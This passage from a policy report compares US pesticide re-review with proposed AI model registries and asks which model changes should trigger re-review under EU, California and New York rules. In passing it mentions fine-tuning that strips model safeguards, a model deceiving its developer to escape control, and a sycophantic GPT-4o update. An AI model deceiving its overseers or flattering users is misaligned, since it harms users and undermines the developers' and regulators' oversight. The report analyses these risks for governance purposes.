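The compute estimate for a model on the EU list has only two significant figures, so a small amount of fine-tuning may not change it. If the estimate were 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fine-tuning with another 1 per cent of that compute would bring the total to 3.838 × 10²⁵, which still rounds to 3.8 × 10²⁵. Better scaffolds and larger budgets for running the model add no training compute.

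The 2023 figures do not apply directly to current models. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' published results, and many of the gains applied only to narrow tasks. Developers now build several of these techniques into their models before release, so the same gains cannot be added again. The hacking results from 2026 are better evidence of the gains still possible. A rise from 2 hours to 14 would not change the EU's compute figure or New York's company details. California's periodic reports might mention it, if the developer had run the test. Even the more detailed registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed would probably miss it, because their 20 per cent margin applies to new versions, and a model given a larger running budget is not a new version.

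## What did repeated review of pesticides achieve?

Since the 1970s, American regulators have been re-examining pesticides already on the market. Congress has given them deadlines, fees and the power to demand new studies. The regulators have removed or restricted many old products, but far more slowly than Congress intended, and some of the most disputed chemicals have stayed on the market past every deadline.

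### How pesticide registration works

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) forbids companies to sell a pesticide in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it. Although it is called registration, this is a form of approval, because EPA examines the evidence and can refuse.

The law treats the active ingredient and the product separately. The active ingredient is the chemical that kills or controls the pest. The product a farmer buys contains one or more active ingredients mixed with solvents and other substances, and is sold under a particular label. EPA assesses the ingredient's dangers once and then deals with each product that contains it. A regulator might similarly assess an AI model once and then look at the systems built on it.

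The label states which crops users may treat, at what dose, and what protective clothing they must wear. Using the product in any other way is an offence. EPA can therefore remove one use of a product while keeping the product on the market.

To register a product, EPA must find that it will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", which includes harm to people. EPA weighs the risks against the benefits, so a fairly dangerous insecticide can stay registered if growers have no good substitute. The standard for residues in food is stricter. EPA sets a maximum residue for each crop, called a tolerance, and must be reasonably certain that residues within that limit will do no harm, whatever the benefit to farmers.

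Most reviews are uneventful. *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision* (Aidala, 2026) describes one such review, of 4-CPA, a chemical that restricts root growth in germinating mung beans. EPA found no risks from the registered products in food, at work or at home.

### Early attempts to review the old products

FIFRA dates from 1947, when it was mainly a law about honest labelling. Until 1964 a company could insist on registering a product "under protest" over officials' objections. When Congress adopted the modern standard in 1972, tens of thousands of products were already on sale, many with little evidence on whether they caused cancer or birth defects or harmed wildlife.

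Congress told EPA to re-register all existing pesticide products within four years. EPA could not, because studies were often missing and a large commercial laboratory, Industrial Bio-Test, turned out to have faked or botched many of the studies EPA did have. Congress extended the deadline, then dropped it in 1978 and told EPA to review ingredients instead of individual products. In 1986 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that EPA had not completed a final reassessment of any of the roughly 600 ingredients then in use.

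The old products stayed on sale during the review. A company with little safety data had no reason to hurry, since each year of delay gave it another year of sales.

### The 1988 programme

Amendments to FIFRA in 1988 changed that incentive for every ingredient first registered before November 1984. They divided the work into five phases:

1. EPA published lists of the ingredients, starting with those used on food.
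2. Makers said whether they wanted to keep each one, identified the missing studies and promised to supply them.
3. Makers summarised and resubmitted the studies they already had.
4. EPA checked for remaining gaps and ordered more data.
5. EPA reviewed everything and decided whether the ingredient was eligible to stay.

To keep an old pesticide registered, companies also had to pay a fee for each ingredient under review and an annual fee for each product. A company that did nothing lost its registration.

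Congress expected the work to take about nine years. In 1996 it added to the job by passing the Food Quality Protection Act, which introduced the "no harm" test for residues. According to EPA's *Pesticide Reregistration Facts*, the agency had to protect infants and children in particular, add up exposure from food, water and home use, and consider the combined effect of pesticides that harm the body in the same way. EPA had to reassess all 9,721 existing tolerances and exemptions within ten years. It completed more than 99 per cent of the reassessments by the August 2006 deadline and the last 84 a year later.

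The ingredient reviews ended in September 2008, days before a deadline that Congress had set in 2003 and almost twenty years after the programme began. EPA's *Reregistration and Other Review Programs Predating Pesticide Registration Review* gives the final figures. The programme covered about 1,150 ingredients in 613 "cases", each consisting of one ingredient or a group of related ones. EPA reached a decision on 384 cases, or 63 per cent. The other 229 ended early because every registration in them had lapsed or been given up.

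Makers dropped most of those 229 cases themselves, usually because they would not pay for the studies or the fees. This was the cheapest part of the programme for EPA, which removed more than a third of the cases without having to prove that anything was dangerous. But it was a crude way to choose which pesticides to remove, because a company might abandon a safe one with small sales and defend a hazardous one that sold well. Growers of minor crops complained about losing products because sales were small.

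EPA's tally does not show how many of the 384 decisions let an ingredient keep all its uses and how many imposed new limits, such as buffer zones around treated fields, protective clothing or bans on particular uses. EPA says the programme significantly improved health and safety, but its figures count decisions and do not measure how many people avoided illness.

#### From the decision to the bottle

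A decision on an ingredient did not by itself change the products on sale. EPA's *Pesticide Reregistration Performance Measures and Goals* (2005) explains that officials first had to decide whether the ingredient was eligible for reregistration and then call in data on each product. There were 24,975 products, about 65 for each case that reached a decision. The table shows their status at the end of September 2016, eight years after the last ingredient decision.

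| Outcome | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Re-registered | 5,121 | 20.5% |
| Amended, because another ingredient in the product was still waiting | 3,491 | 14.0% |
| Cancelled | 11,702 | 46.9% |
| Suspended | 40 | 0.2% |
| Still pending | 4,621 | 18.5% |

Product decisions peaked at 1,769 in fiscal 2009 and fell to 483, including 404 cancellations, in fiscal 2016 (EPA, 2017). At the 2016 pace, deciding on the pending products would have taken more than nine further years. EPA was still reporting on this work in 2024, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Issues Annual Progress Report on Pesticide Reregistration Performance Measures and Goals* (2024).

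So the programme was slower than its 2008 completion date suggests. A farmer could keep buying a product with the old label for years after EPA decided that the ingredient needed stricter limits.

### A review every fifteen years

The 1988 programme was a one-time clean-up of old entries. Since 2007, FIFRA has required EPA to review every registered pesticide at least once every fifteen years, in a process called registration review.

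Under EPA's *Subpart C Registration Review Procedures*, all the products in a case share one review schedule. The schedule generally starts on the date EPA registered the oldest product in the case or the date it signed the re-registration decision, whichever is later. Adding a product generally does not restart the schedule, so a company can't postpone a review by launching a new version of an old pesticide. EPA also avoids keeping a separate schedule for each of thousands of products.

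In each review, EPA opens a public file, plans the work, orders any missing data and publishes a draft risk assessment. It then proposes a decision, takes comments and issues an interim or final decision. An interim decision can impose new limits before EPA finishes the work required for a final one, such as checking the effects on endangered species, which has been extremely slow.

#### The two deadlines

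EPA had until 1 October 2022 to review the 726 cases registered before October 2007. According to the National Law Review, it had issued decisions in 582 of them, of which only 151 were final and 431 were interim. EPA (2023) blamed the delay on urgent work on disinfectants during the COVID-19 pandemic, late data from companies, lawsuits and the difficulty of reviewing the remaining chemicals.

Congress then moved the deadline to 1 October 2026. Newer ingredients also fell due in the meantime, which raised the total to 789 cases. Messina (2024), the director of EPA's pesticide office, reported that 616 of them had an interim or final decision by the end of September 2023, leaving 173. To finish on time, EPA would have needed to make about 58 decisions a year. EPA (2025) set out goals of seven interim decisions and one final decision for fiscal 2025.

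EPA almost certainly missed the October 2026 deadline, though a full count does not appear to be public yet. In May, the agency's internal watchdog counted 799 cases due and said that reviews were lagging (EPA OIG, 2026). The review of glyphosate, the world's best-known weedkiller, was still under way on 22 September 2026, when EPA announced a new scientific partnership on the chemical (EPA, *Agriculture News and Alerts*). EPA had issued an interim decision on glyphosate in 2020 but withdrew it two years later, after a court rejected its findings on human health. The mung bean chemical got its final decision on 28 September, three days before the deadline.

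The meaning of the deadline has also softened. In 2023 EPA described it as the date for final decisions, but in 2024 slides Messina called it the deadline for the "first phase" of review, which includes interim decisions. Only 20 per cent of cases had final decisions in April 2023.

A pesticide can stay on the market if EPA misses the deadline for reviewing it, and EPA must use a separate cancellation procedure to remove it against its maker's wishes. Automatic removal would pressure companies to send in their data, but it would also punish them and farmers for EPA's delays.

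#### Did the second look find anything?

Repeated review often led to new restrictions on pesticides. By the first deadline, EPA had cancelled some or all uses in 120 cases, roughly a fifth of those with a decision. It had imposed new limits in 70 per cent of decisions on conventional pesticides and 51 per cent of those on antimicrobials, such as disinfectants.

These ingredients had already been re-registered or had entered the market after 1984 under newer rules. If one thorough review were enough, the second would have changed much less. Some of the new limits may reflect stricter policy or better methods for estimating exposure rather than newly discovered hazards, but regulators would have missed those improvements too if they had reviewed each ingredient only once.

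#### Who pays for it

Companies pay a fee when they apply for something new and an annual fee to keep a product on the market, which mainly funds re-review. EPA's *FY 2025 Pesticide Registration Improvement Act (PRIA) Annual Report* (2026) says that fees normally cover about a third of the pesticide programme and Congress is supposed to provide the rest. The law allows EPA to charge application fees only if Congress appropriates at least $166 million. In fiscal 2025 Congress provided about $138 million but let the agency keep charging them.

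New applications have their own statutory deadlines, and EPA completed 65 per cent of these applications late that year. Re-review competes with this work for the same scientists. An applicant who is waiting to sell a new product will press EPA for an answer, while the maker of an old product may be happy to wait.

### Tools between reviews

If a pesticide turns out to be dangerous, FIFRA gives EPA several ways to act before the next 15-year review. Most of them depend on what companies submit.

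#### Orders for new data

EPA can order the makers of a registered pesticide to carry out new studies at their own expense. A maker has 90 days to say how it will comply, and EPA can suspend the product if the data do not arrive. In November 2025, for example, EPA updated its review of whether the weedkiller paraquat can evaporate from treated fields, then ordered more data from the manufacturers (Messina 2026, *AAPCO Meeting*). EPA can also put the most worrying cases first, and is ordering hormone studies early for pesticides that have shown signs of affecting oestrogen or androgen, according to its *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals*.

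An order for studies works only if EPA enforces it. In 2013 the agency ordered more than twenty studies of DCPA, a weedkiller used on broccoli and onions, including one on the thyroid. AMVAC, the company that sold DCPA, did not submit the thyroid study until August 2022. The study showed that exposure during pregnancy could alter the thyroid hormones of the fetus, which can impair brain development. EPA suspended DCPA in August 2024, its first emergency suspension of a pesticide in almost forty years. EPA already had the power to stop sales immediately, but it lacked the evidence to do so while AMVAC kept selling DCPA without submitting the study.

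Late data also delay the ordinary reviews. EPA's *Upcoming Registration Review Actions* omits several cases from the schedule because nobody knows when the necessary data will arrive.

#### The duty to report harm

A company that learns of harmful effects after registration must tell EPA, even if EPA hasn't asked. It generally has 30 days to submit a relevant study and 15 days to report a death. This matters because the company usually hears about problems first, from customers and its own research.

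Repeated review also relies on the maker to give officials evidence against its own product. In 2011 a DuPont weedkiller called Imprelis damaged or killed large numbers of trees on lawns and golf courses, and EPA ordered the company to stop selling it. EPA later alleged that DuPont had failed 18 times to submit reports about possible harm. DuPont settled in 2014 for about $1.85 million, a small sum compared with the sales of a successful pesticide.

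#### Conditional registration

Since 1978 EPA has been able to register some products before all the data are in. One reason was that it seemed unfair to keep a new product off the market until its maker had filled gaps in the data, when an older product that was "identical or substantially similar" was already on sale with the same gaps. EPA can also register a new active ingredient conditionally, for long enough to complete the missing studies, if it expects no unreasonable harm in the meantime and the use is in the public interest.

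GAO examined conditional registrations in August 2013 and found that EPA did not know how many it had granted. Staff could not change a product's status in the database from conditional to unconditional after the company had supplied the required data. They had also wrongly classified some products as conditional, including products that only needed a change of wording on the packet. GAO traced these errors to weak guidance, training and oversight.

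The more serious finding was that EPA had no reliable way to track whether the promised studies had arrived on time or whether anyone had reviewed them. Officials tended to find out when a company applied for some other change. A product could therefore stay on sale for years without the evidence its registration depended on. GAO recommended better tracking, and EPA said it was designing a new system. EPA's annual report for fiscal 2025 still has an entry for conditional-registration data under "Database Enhancements".

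Conditional entry is attractive for any technology that develops faster than the tests for it. But it depends on a reliable list of what each company still has to submit and by when, which EPA lacked for 35 years.

### Chlorpyrifos

Farmers have used the insecticide chlorpyrifos since 1965. Like other organophosphates, it attacks the nervous system by blocking an enzyme that nerves need. In 2000 its makers agreed with EPA to end nearly all household uses because of the risk to children, and in 2006 the remaining uses passed re-registration.

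In September 2007 two environmental groups petitioned EPA to revoke every chlorpyrifos tolerance, which would end the pesticide's use on food. They relied partly on new studies of mothers and children, including one by Columbia University, that linked exposure before birth to poorer mental development. EPA had based its safety limits on the pesticide's effect on the enzyme cholinesterase, and these studies suggested harm at doses too low to affect the enzyme much.

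After eight years, EPA had still not given a final answer on the petition, so a federal appeals court set a deadline in August 2015. That autumn EPA proposed to revoke the tolerances, but in March 2017, under a new administration, it rejected the petition. It confirmed the rejection in 2019, arguing that the studies were not reliable enough. One of its objections was that Columbia had not shared its raw data, which the university had withheld to protect the families' privacy.

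In April 2021 the same court ruled that EPA had applied the law backwards. The agency could keep a tolerance only if it was reasonably certain that the residue was safe, so doubt about the evidence was a reason to revoke. EPA revoked all of the tolerances that August. Growers sued in a different appeals court, which restored the tolerances in November 2023 because EPA had not properly considered keeping those for eleven crops on which its own scientists had thought the pesticide might be safe to use. In December 2024, more than seventeen years after the petition, EPA proposed to keep the tolerances for those eleven crops and revoke the rest.

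The problem with chlorpyrifos was known. The delay came from a scientific dispute, which two administrations resolved in opposite ways, and from the pesticide staying on sale for most of that dispute. Others acted faster. Hawaii passed a ban in 2018, California ended nearly all use in 2020, and the largest manufacturer stopped making it the same year.

Other entries have histories nearly as long. Messina's March 2026 list of lawsuits includes one seeking an answer to a 2021 petition on 13 organophosphates, and another about a 2020 petition on five neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that can harm bees. EPA opened a special investigation of the weedkiller atrazine in 1994 and has since merged it into registration review. Opponents are challenging the resulting interim decision in court.

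A fixed review date can make officials look at an entry again, but they may still disagree about it. In the hardest cases, who has to prove what and whether the product stays on sale until officials decide matter more than the date.

### The chemicals that nobody had to review

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which covers most industrial chemicals other than pesticides, drugs and food additives, shows what can happen when a law creates a list but no duty to re-examine the chemicals on it. EPA compiled an inventory of the roughly 62,000 chemicals already in use, and grandfathering allowed their makers to keep making them without showing that they were safe.

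A company with a new chemical had to notify EPA 90 days before making it. To order tests on a grandfathered chemical, EPA first had to show that it might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to large amounts of it, which was hard to do without tests. GAO found that in roughly thirty years EPA had required testing of fewer than 200 of the grandfathered chemicals and had restricted only five. One of the five was asbestos, and a court overturned most of EPA's ban on it in 1991.

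The 1988 pesticide programme and the law on industrial chemicals both began with a large stock of old, poorly studied products. Pesticide makers had to pay and produce data or withdraw their products, and 229 of 613 cases dropped out. Makers of industrial chemicals faced no such requirement, and nearly all their products stayed on the market.

Grandfathering also favoured old chemicals over new ones. A company that invented a safer solvent had to notify EPA and risk a demand for tests, while its competitor could go on selling the old one.

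Congress reformed the law in 2016. EPA must now set priorities among the existing chemicals, evaluate the most worrying and deal with any unreasonable risk it finds. EPA OIG counts more than 70,000 existing chemicals, though an EPA update in 2019 found only about 41,000 in active use. The reform requires at least 20 evaluations to be under way at any time, each lasting about three years. At that minimum pace, EPA would need about 6,000 years to evaluate the 41,000, so the program's success depends almost entirely on EPA choosing the right chemicals to evaluate first.

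The reform also required EPA to make an explicit decision on every new chemical. Previously, a company could go ahead if the agency did not respond. EPA's Office of Inspector General says the change increased the new-chemical workload about fivefold and that staffing did not keep up. A 2023 audit found that EPA was missing its legal deadlines for these reviews.

The EU has avoided the worst of this with AI, because its extra time for older models is not a permanent exemption.

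### A fixed molecule and a changing model

The chlorpyrifos sold now is the same molecule that farmers bought in 1965, although knowledge about it and the ways people use it have changed. The fifteen-year review cycle is slow, but each review covers the same molecule, so evidence can accumulate. A study from the 1990s still applies to today's product, and a reviewer in 2026 can add new findings to a file that others began decades ago.

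AI systems themselves also change, as GPT-4o did with its updates. An old test result may apply to a version that customers no longer use, or understate what the tested version can do with better tools. An AI registry could adopt the pesticide programme's fees, data orders and burden of proof, but each piece of evidence would need to identify the exact version tested and the test conditions.

Removal also works differently for pesticides and AI models. When EPA cancels a pesticide, sales stop and existing supplies eventually run out. A company can withdraw a model faster if it runs the model on its own computers, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it indefinitely.

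Pesticide makers adjust recipes and reword labels even when a product's active ingredients stay the same, and EPA lets them make some minor changes with little review. Still, the agency began fiscal 2025 with a backlog of nearly 13,000 applications outside its main fee system, including many for these small changes, and ended the year with around 9,000. An AI registry that required a filing for every update would risk a similar backlog.

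## Which changes to an AI model should trigger re-review?

Officials who re-examined a model after every update would soon have a backlog like the EPA's, but if they waited for a fixed date, they could miss months of changes. The EU, California and New York each have rules about which changes matter, and American medical device law lets officials approve some changes in advance.

### Changes by the original developer

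The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything the developer does to a model after its main pre-training run begins, even after release, as work on the same model. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers compress models, merge them and train them on one another's outputs, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

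A developer therefore can't avoid its duties by retraining a model and renaming it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with more training after pre-training, would probably count as the same model. But a listed model can also improve a great deal without the developer having to notify the Commission again. The developer must instead keep its documentation current and assess risks throughout the model's life, with fuller assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions.

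If a model starts below the EU threshold, the developer has to keep adding up the computation used to train it. If pre-training takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a later round of reinforcement learning takes 2 × 10²⁴, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is above the threshold, and the developer must notify the Commission. The total includes the computation used to generate private training data, even data the developer discards. It excludes the computation used to train a stronger model that the developer distills from, so distillation can make a model much more capable while adding little to its total.

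After the Commission excuses a model from the systemic-risk class, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the developer learns that the original information was seriously incomplete or wrong. For example, the Commission might excuse a model based on forecast test scores, and the developer might then find that the finished model does much better. The Commission can then reverse its decision. This trigger is sensible because it depends on the reasons for the original decision, whatever caused the facts to change.

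### The triggers in the EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is much more specific about re-review. Signing it is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

Before releasing such a model, a signatory writes a report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, so the developer sets some of its own triggers in advance. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously weakened the explanation. The code's examples include:

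- one of the listed conditions has occurred;
- more training, new tools or a larger computing budget at run time has materially changed the model;
- people are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- better testing methods suggest that the earlier assessment was wrong.

This list covers most of the drift found in tests of current models, including capability gains made without changing the parameters. It also means that an accident involving one company's model can trigger a review of a competitor's similar model.

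Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model meets the code's test for being as safe as an accepted reference model. The exemption for unchanged models is the weakest part of this rule, because a developer may not know that a model can do more until it tests the model again with a larger budget.

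The code partly deals with this by requiring lighter tests between full assessments. Developers choose when to run them, based for example on elapsed time, training compute, computing power in use or who has access. But the code gives no figure for a "material" change, so if two companies made the same change, only one might update its report.

### Changes by outsiders

The EU uses a different test when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. The modifier becomes responsible as a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the European Commission looks for modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model is on the systemic-risk list, the Commission presumes the new model belongs there too, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

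The threshold is a share of the original compute because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computation. The European Commission expects a change above a third to alter the risks in ways the original developer could not have foreseen. That is reasonable, but smaller changes can matter too. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent of the original compute and can remove a model's safeguards. The Commission says in its FAQ that the high threshold will exempt most fine-tuning from these duties, which it presents as a benefit to innovation.

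The rule has a gap when a company modifies a model repeatedly. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a company modifies the model three times, using 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each time, each change falls below the threshold, although the total of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP exceeds it.

| Modification | Compute used (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) | Total as a share of the original |
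|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 × 10²⁵ | 20% |
| Second | 0.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 40% |
| Third | 0.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 60% |

No single change reaches a third, but the first two together exceed it. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not specify whether to add such changes together. It advises companies to keep a running total because the Act counts compute cumulatively elsewhere. A running total would not help if three companies made one change each, each starting from the previous company's model.

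If a company modifying a systemic-risk model cannot find out or estimate the model's original training compute, the guidelines replace the usual threshold with a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Each of the three changes would exceed that figure. So the same modification could make a company responsible or not, depending on whether the original developer had disclosed the training compute.

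When a change falls below the threshold, it is unclear who must account for it. The law firm Orrick thinks the guidelines imply that the original developer stays responsible, unless perhaps the modifier releases the model under its own name. It suggests contracts that require customers to report modifications and allow audits. These could work for paying customers but would do little about anonymous users who download an open-weight model.

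The Commission could fix the counting problem by adding up all the training compute used since the last reviewed version, whoever used it. Anyone who modified the model would pass the running total on with it. The Commission would need a different trigger for changes that take little compute, such as removing safeguards.

### "Substantially modified" models in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new report by the time it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The text in AGORA does not define that phrase and leaves large developers to set their own test in their safety frameworks.

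Companies must follow the test they publish, and the law forbids materially false statements about whether they have done so. But they can choose a lenient test. One company might treat a 10 per cent gain on its hacking evaluation as substantial, while another might require 50 per cent. If both improved a model's score by 30 per cent, both would be obeying the law, but only the first would have to publish a new report.

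Frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less also have to report on substantially modified models but do not have to publish a framework, so outsiders may have no way to find out what test they use.

SB 53 is also weak on changes that involve no training. Its definition of how to count compute mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but not tools or compute used at run time. A developer could plausibly conclude that letting a model use more compute at run time does not create a modified version.

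New York will use the same wording from January 2027, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the reporting duty mirrors California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* shows that developers in New York will also set their own test for a substantial modification. However, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the state's new office can make rules. It might set one test for every company, so that none could gain by choosing a lenient one.

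Neither state has an equivalent of the EU's one-third rule. DWT describes New York's exemption for companies that only build on others' models. The exemption clearly covers a firm that adds a search tool to a chatbot, but it is less clear whether it covers a firm that downloads a frontier model and retrains it.

### Approving changes in advance

American medical device law offers a way to allow frequent updates without giving up review. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application for a new device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without applying again. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* requires the device to be safe and effective even if the manufacturer makes none of them.

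The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies this to devices that use AI. A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, officials recommend that a plan include a limited number of specific changes that the company can verify. The changes should generally keep the device within its original purpose.

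The officials give the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the system to make it faster, provided that its accuracy does not fall below a set level. Retraining makes image processing 20 per cent faster and accuracy stays within the limit, so the manufacturer does not need to apply again. The manufacturer then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug. The plan does not include that change, so the manufacturer must apply again before selling the new version.

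Companies have used these plans for real updates. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, on patients whose data was not used to train it. But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 per cent) had a plan.

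The EU has a similar exception for high-risk AI systems. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, unless the provider described the change during the first one. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act does not specify how detailed that description must be.

#### Would this work for general-purpose models?

A plan works for Fibresolve because the product has a single task and a clear measure of success. A general-purpose model has neither, and training that improves one ability can affect others that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o passed the company's standard tests, so a plan based on those tests might well have allowed it.

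The FDA's plans also guard mainly against a device getting worse. A registry's plans would also have to guard against a model getting better at something dangerous, so they would need upper limits as well as lower ones. For example, a developer might be allowed to retrain a model as long as its score on a hacking test rose by no more than 10 per cent, its safeguards blocked at least as many harmful requests as before, and it got no new tools.

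*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an FDA plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new purposes or unrestricted replacement of the model. Those limits would exclude many of the updates AI developers most want to make. Plans could still cover routine work such as fixing errors, adding languages or cutting costs, which would leave officials more time to review larger changes.

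One detail of the FDA's approach deserves copying. The manufacturer's assessment compares each changed version with the original, and also considers the combined effect of all the planned changes. The 2024 registry proposal by McKernon and colleagues would require full registration when a new version exceeded the best member of its family by some margin, such as 20 per cent. If each new version then became the best member, a developer could release five in a row, each 15 per cent better than the last, without reaching the margin. Together they would double the score:

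1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01.

Comparing every version with the last one that officials reviewed would prevent this.

### Four kinds of trigger

Most of these rules use one or more of four triggers: elapsed time, a defined change, a measured gain in ability, or new evidence of harm.

**Elapsed time** is the easiest trigger to enforce, since anyone can check whether a date has passed. It can also catch problems that nobody has noticed. The main decision is how long to wait between reviews: the EU code sets six months, New York's company registrations last two years, and American pesticide reviews can be fifteen years apart. If changes are equally likely at any time, the average wait for a review is half the interval, or three months under the EU code and a year under a two-year cycle. If a developer's successive versions improved at AISI's faster estimated rate for hacking, with time horizons doubling every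 4.7 months, those horizons would grow about 2.4-fold in six months and 34-fold in two years.

**A defined change** is a listed action by the developer, such as retraining a model or connecting it to the internet. The developer knows about it beforehand, so review can come before release. But officials have to predict which actions will matter, and developers will look for useful changes that aren't on the list, much as makers of synthetic cannabinoids looked for compounds that weren't on lists of banned drugs.

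**A measured gain** is closest to what officials want to know, and it doesn't matter how the developer achieved it. But somebody has to run the test, and scores vary by chance. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and officials test it twice without changing anything. The standard error of the difference between the two scores, which is its typical size by chance, is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.07,

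or 7 percentage points. The second score would be at least 5 points higher about one time in four, so a 5-point trigger would cause many pointless reviews. With 1,000 tasks, a rise that large would happen by chance only about once in 80 pairs of tests. Long agent tasks are expensive, however, and few test sets have 1,000 of them.

**New evidence of harm** can reveal a danger that every test missed, but it often comes late. What gets reported also depends on how harm is defined. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, notes that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because it is not a reportable event.

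California has a similar problem. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the term mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer. The EU code is better because it also covers near misses, which lets officials act before anyone is injured.

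The table shows how the four triggers apply to five common changes. It assumes a review every six months and a list of defined changes that includes major retraining and new tools.

| Change | Elapsed time | Defined change | Measured gain | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor fix, such as correcting date formats | Reviewed at the next date, probably needlessly | No review | No review, apart from false alarms | Only if the fix causes a problem |
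| New round of reinforcement learning | Up to six months late | Review before release | Review if the test covers the improved skill | After harm or a near miss |
| Added tools, such as web access | Up to six months late | Review before release | Review if testers use the new tools | After harm or a near miss |
| Larger running budget | Up to six months late, and only if testers use the larger budget | Missed unless the list includes budgets | Review if testers use the larger budget | After harm or a near miss |
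| Third-party fine-tune | Missed if officials review only the original | Under the EU rule, usually only above a third of the original compute | Missed unless someone finds and tests the copy | Often the first sign |

A defined change works best as a trigger for re-review when it covers new training or new tools, because the developer controls both. It works badly for running budgets, because if a company sells access by the token, a customer can spend more without anyone at the company making a decision. Officials should therefore use a budget well above normal use when they test the model at the first review, so that a customer's later spending is less likely to take it beyond what they tested.

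None of the four triggers works well for third-party fine-tunes of open-weight models. It is best to address these before the original release, by testing how easily a small amount of training can remove the safeguards or bring out dangerous skills. After release, officials depend mainly on incident reports and on checking the most popular modified copies.

### How much filing is too much?

The burden depends mostly on how many changes lead to a full review. Suppose a registry has 20 models in active development, and a full review takes 20 working days. If each model had five major updates a year, as GPT-4o did, officials would need to do 100 reviews. That would take 2,000 working days, or about nine people working full time for a year. If developers changed their models every week and each change needed a review, there would be 1,040 reviews a year, requiring about 95 people, and most of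 the extra work would go on minor changes such as correcting date formats.

Too many filings also make important ones easier to miss. A reviewer who has approved 50 harmless updates in a row may not read the next one carefully.

But a registry with too few triggers can be badly out of date. If officials had based their security rules on AISI's hacking results at the smaller token budget, that mistake would have done much more harm than an unnecessary review.

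The two concerns are easier to balance if not every filing leads to a review. Developers could log every change, including the version's digital fingerprint, the compute added, any new tools and the largest budget on offer, and send the log to the registry monthly. This would take little work because most developers presumably track this information already. A major change would require a short set of standard tests, and officials would start a full review only if the results showed a substantial capability gain or weaker safeguards. A serious incident would trigger a full review immediately. Every model still in wide use would also get a full review at fixed intervals, in case the other triggers had missed something.

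Officials could also use the log to check the developer's judgement. If a model's abilities jumped between two full reviews, they could look back to see which change was responsible and add that kind of change to the list.

### Can people use the model during the review?

A medical device manufacturer that wants to make a significant change outside its plan must apply before selling the new version, but it can normally keep selling the old one. By contrast, old pesticides stay on sale while EPA reviews them.

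The EU code is in between, because a signatory must complete its own assessment before it releases a deliberate change but does not need official permission. The signatory normally has five business days to give the AI Office the updated report. If the office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can take up to 15 further business days, but it must promptly send a shorter interim report. A short-lived update like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o could therefore be released and withdrawn before officials had the full report.

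Officials can still test and restrict models after release, using the powers that Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer's duties continue while it disputes its model's classification, so it gains nothing by prolonging the dispute.

Requiring a new version of an AI model to wait for review would give its developer a reason to submit test results as soon as possible. AMVAC could go on selling DCPA for years without submitting the thyroid study, so it had little reason to hurry. Customers could keep using the previous version of the model during the review, so waiting would usually do only modest harm.

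Developers should be able to make some changes without waiting for review. If OpenAI had needed permission to alter GPT-4o's standing instructions or restore the earlier version, the sycophantic model would have stayed in use for longer. A developer should be free to return to a version that officials have already reviewed, unless that version is under suspicion. It should also be able to fix an urgent security problem first and file afterwards.

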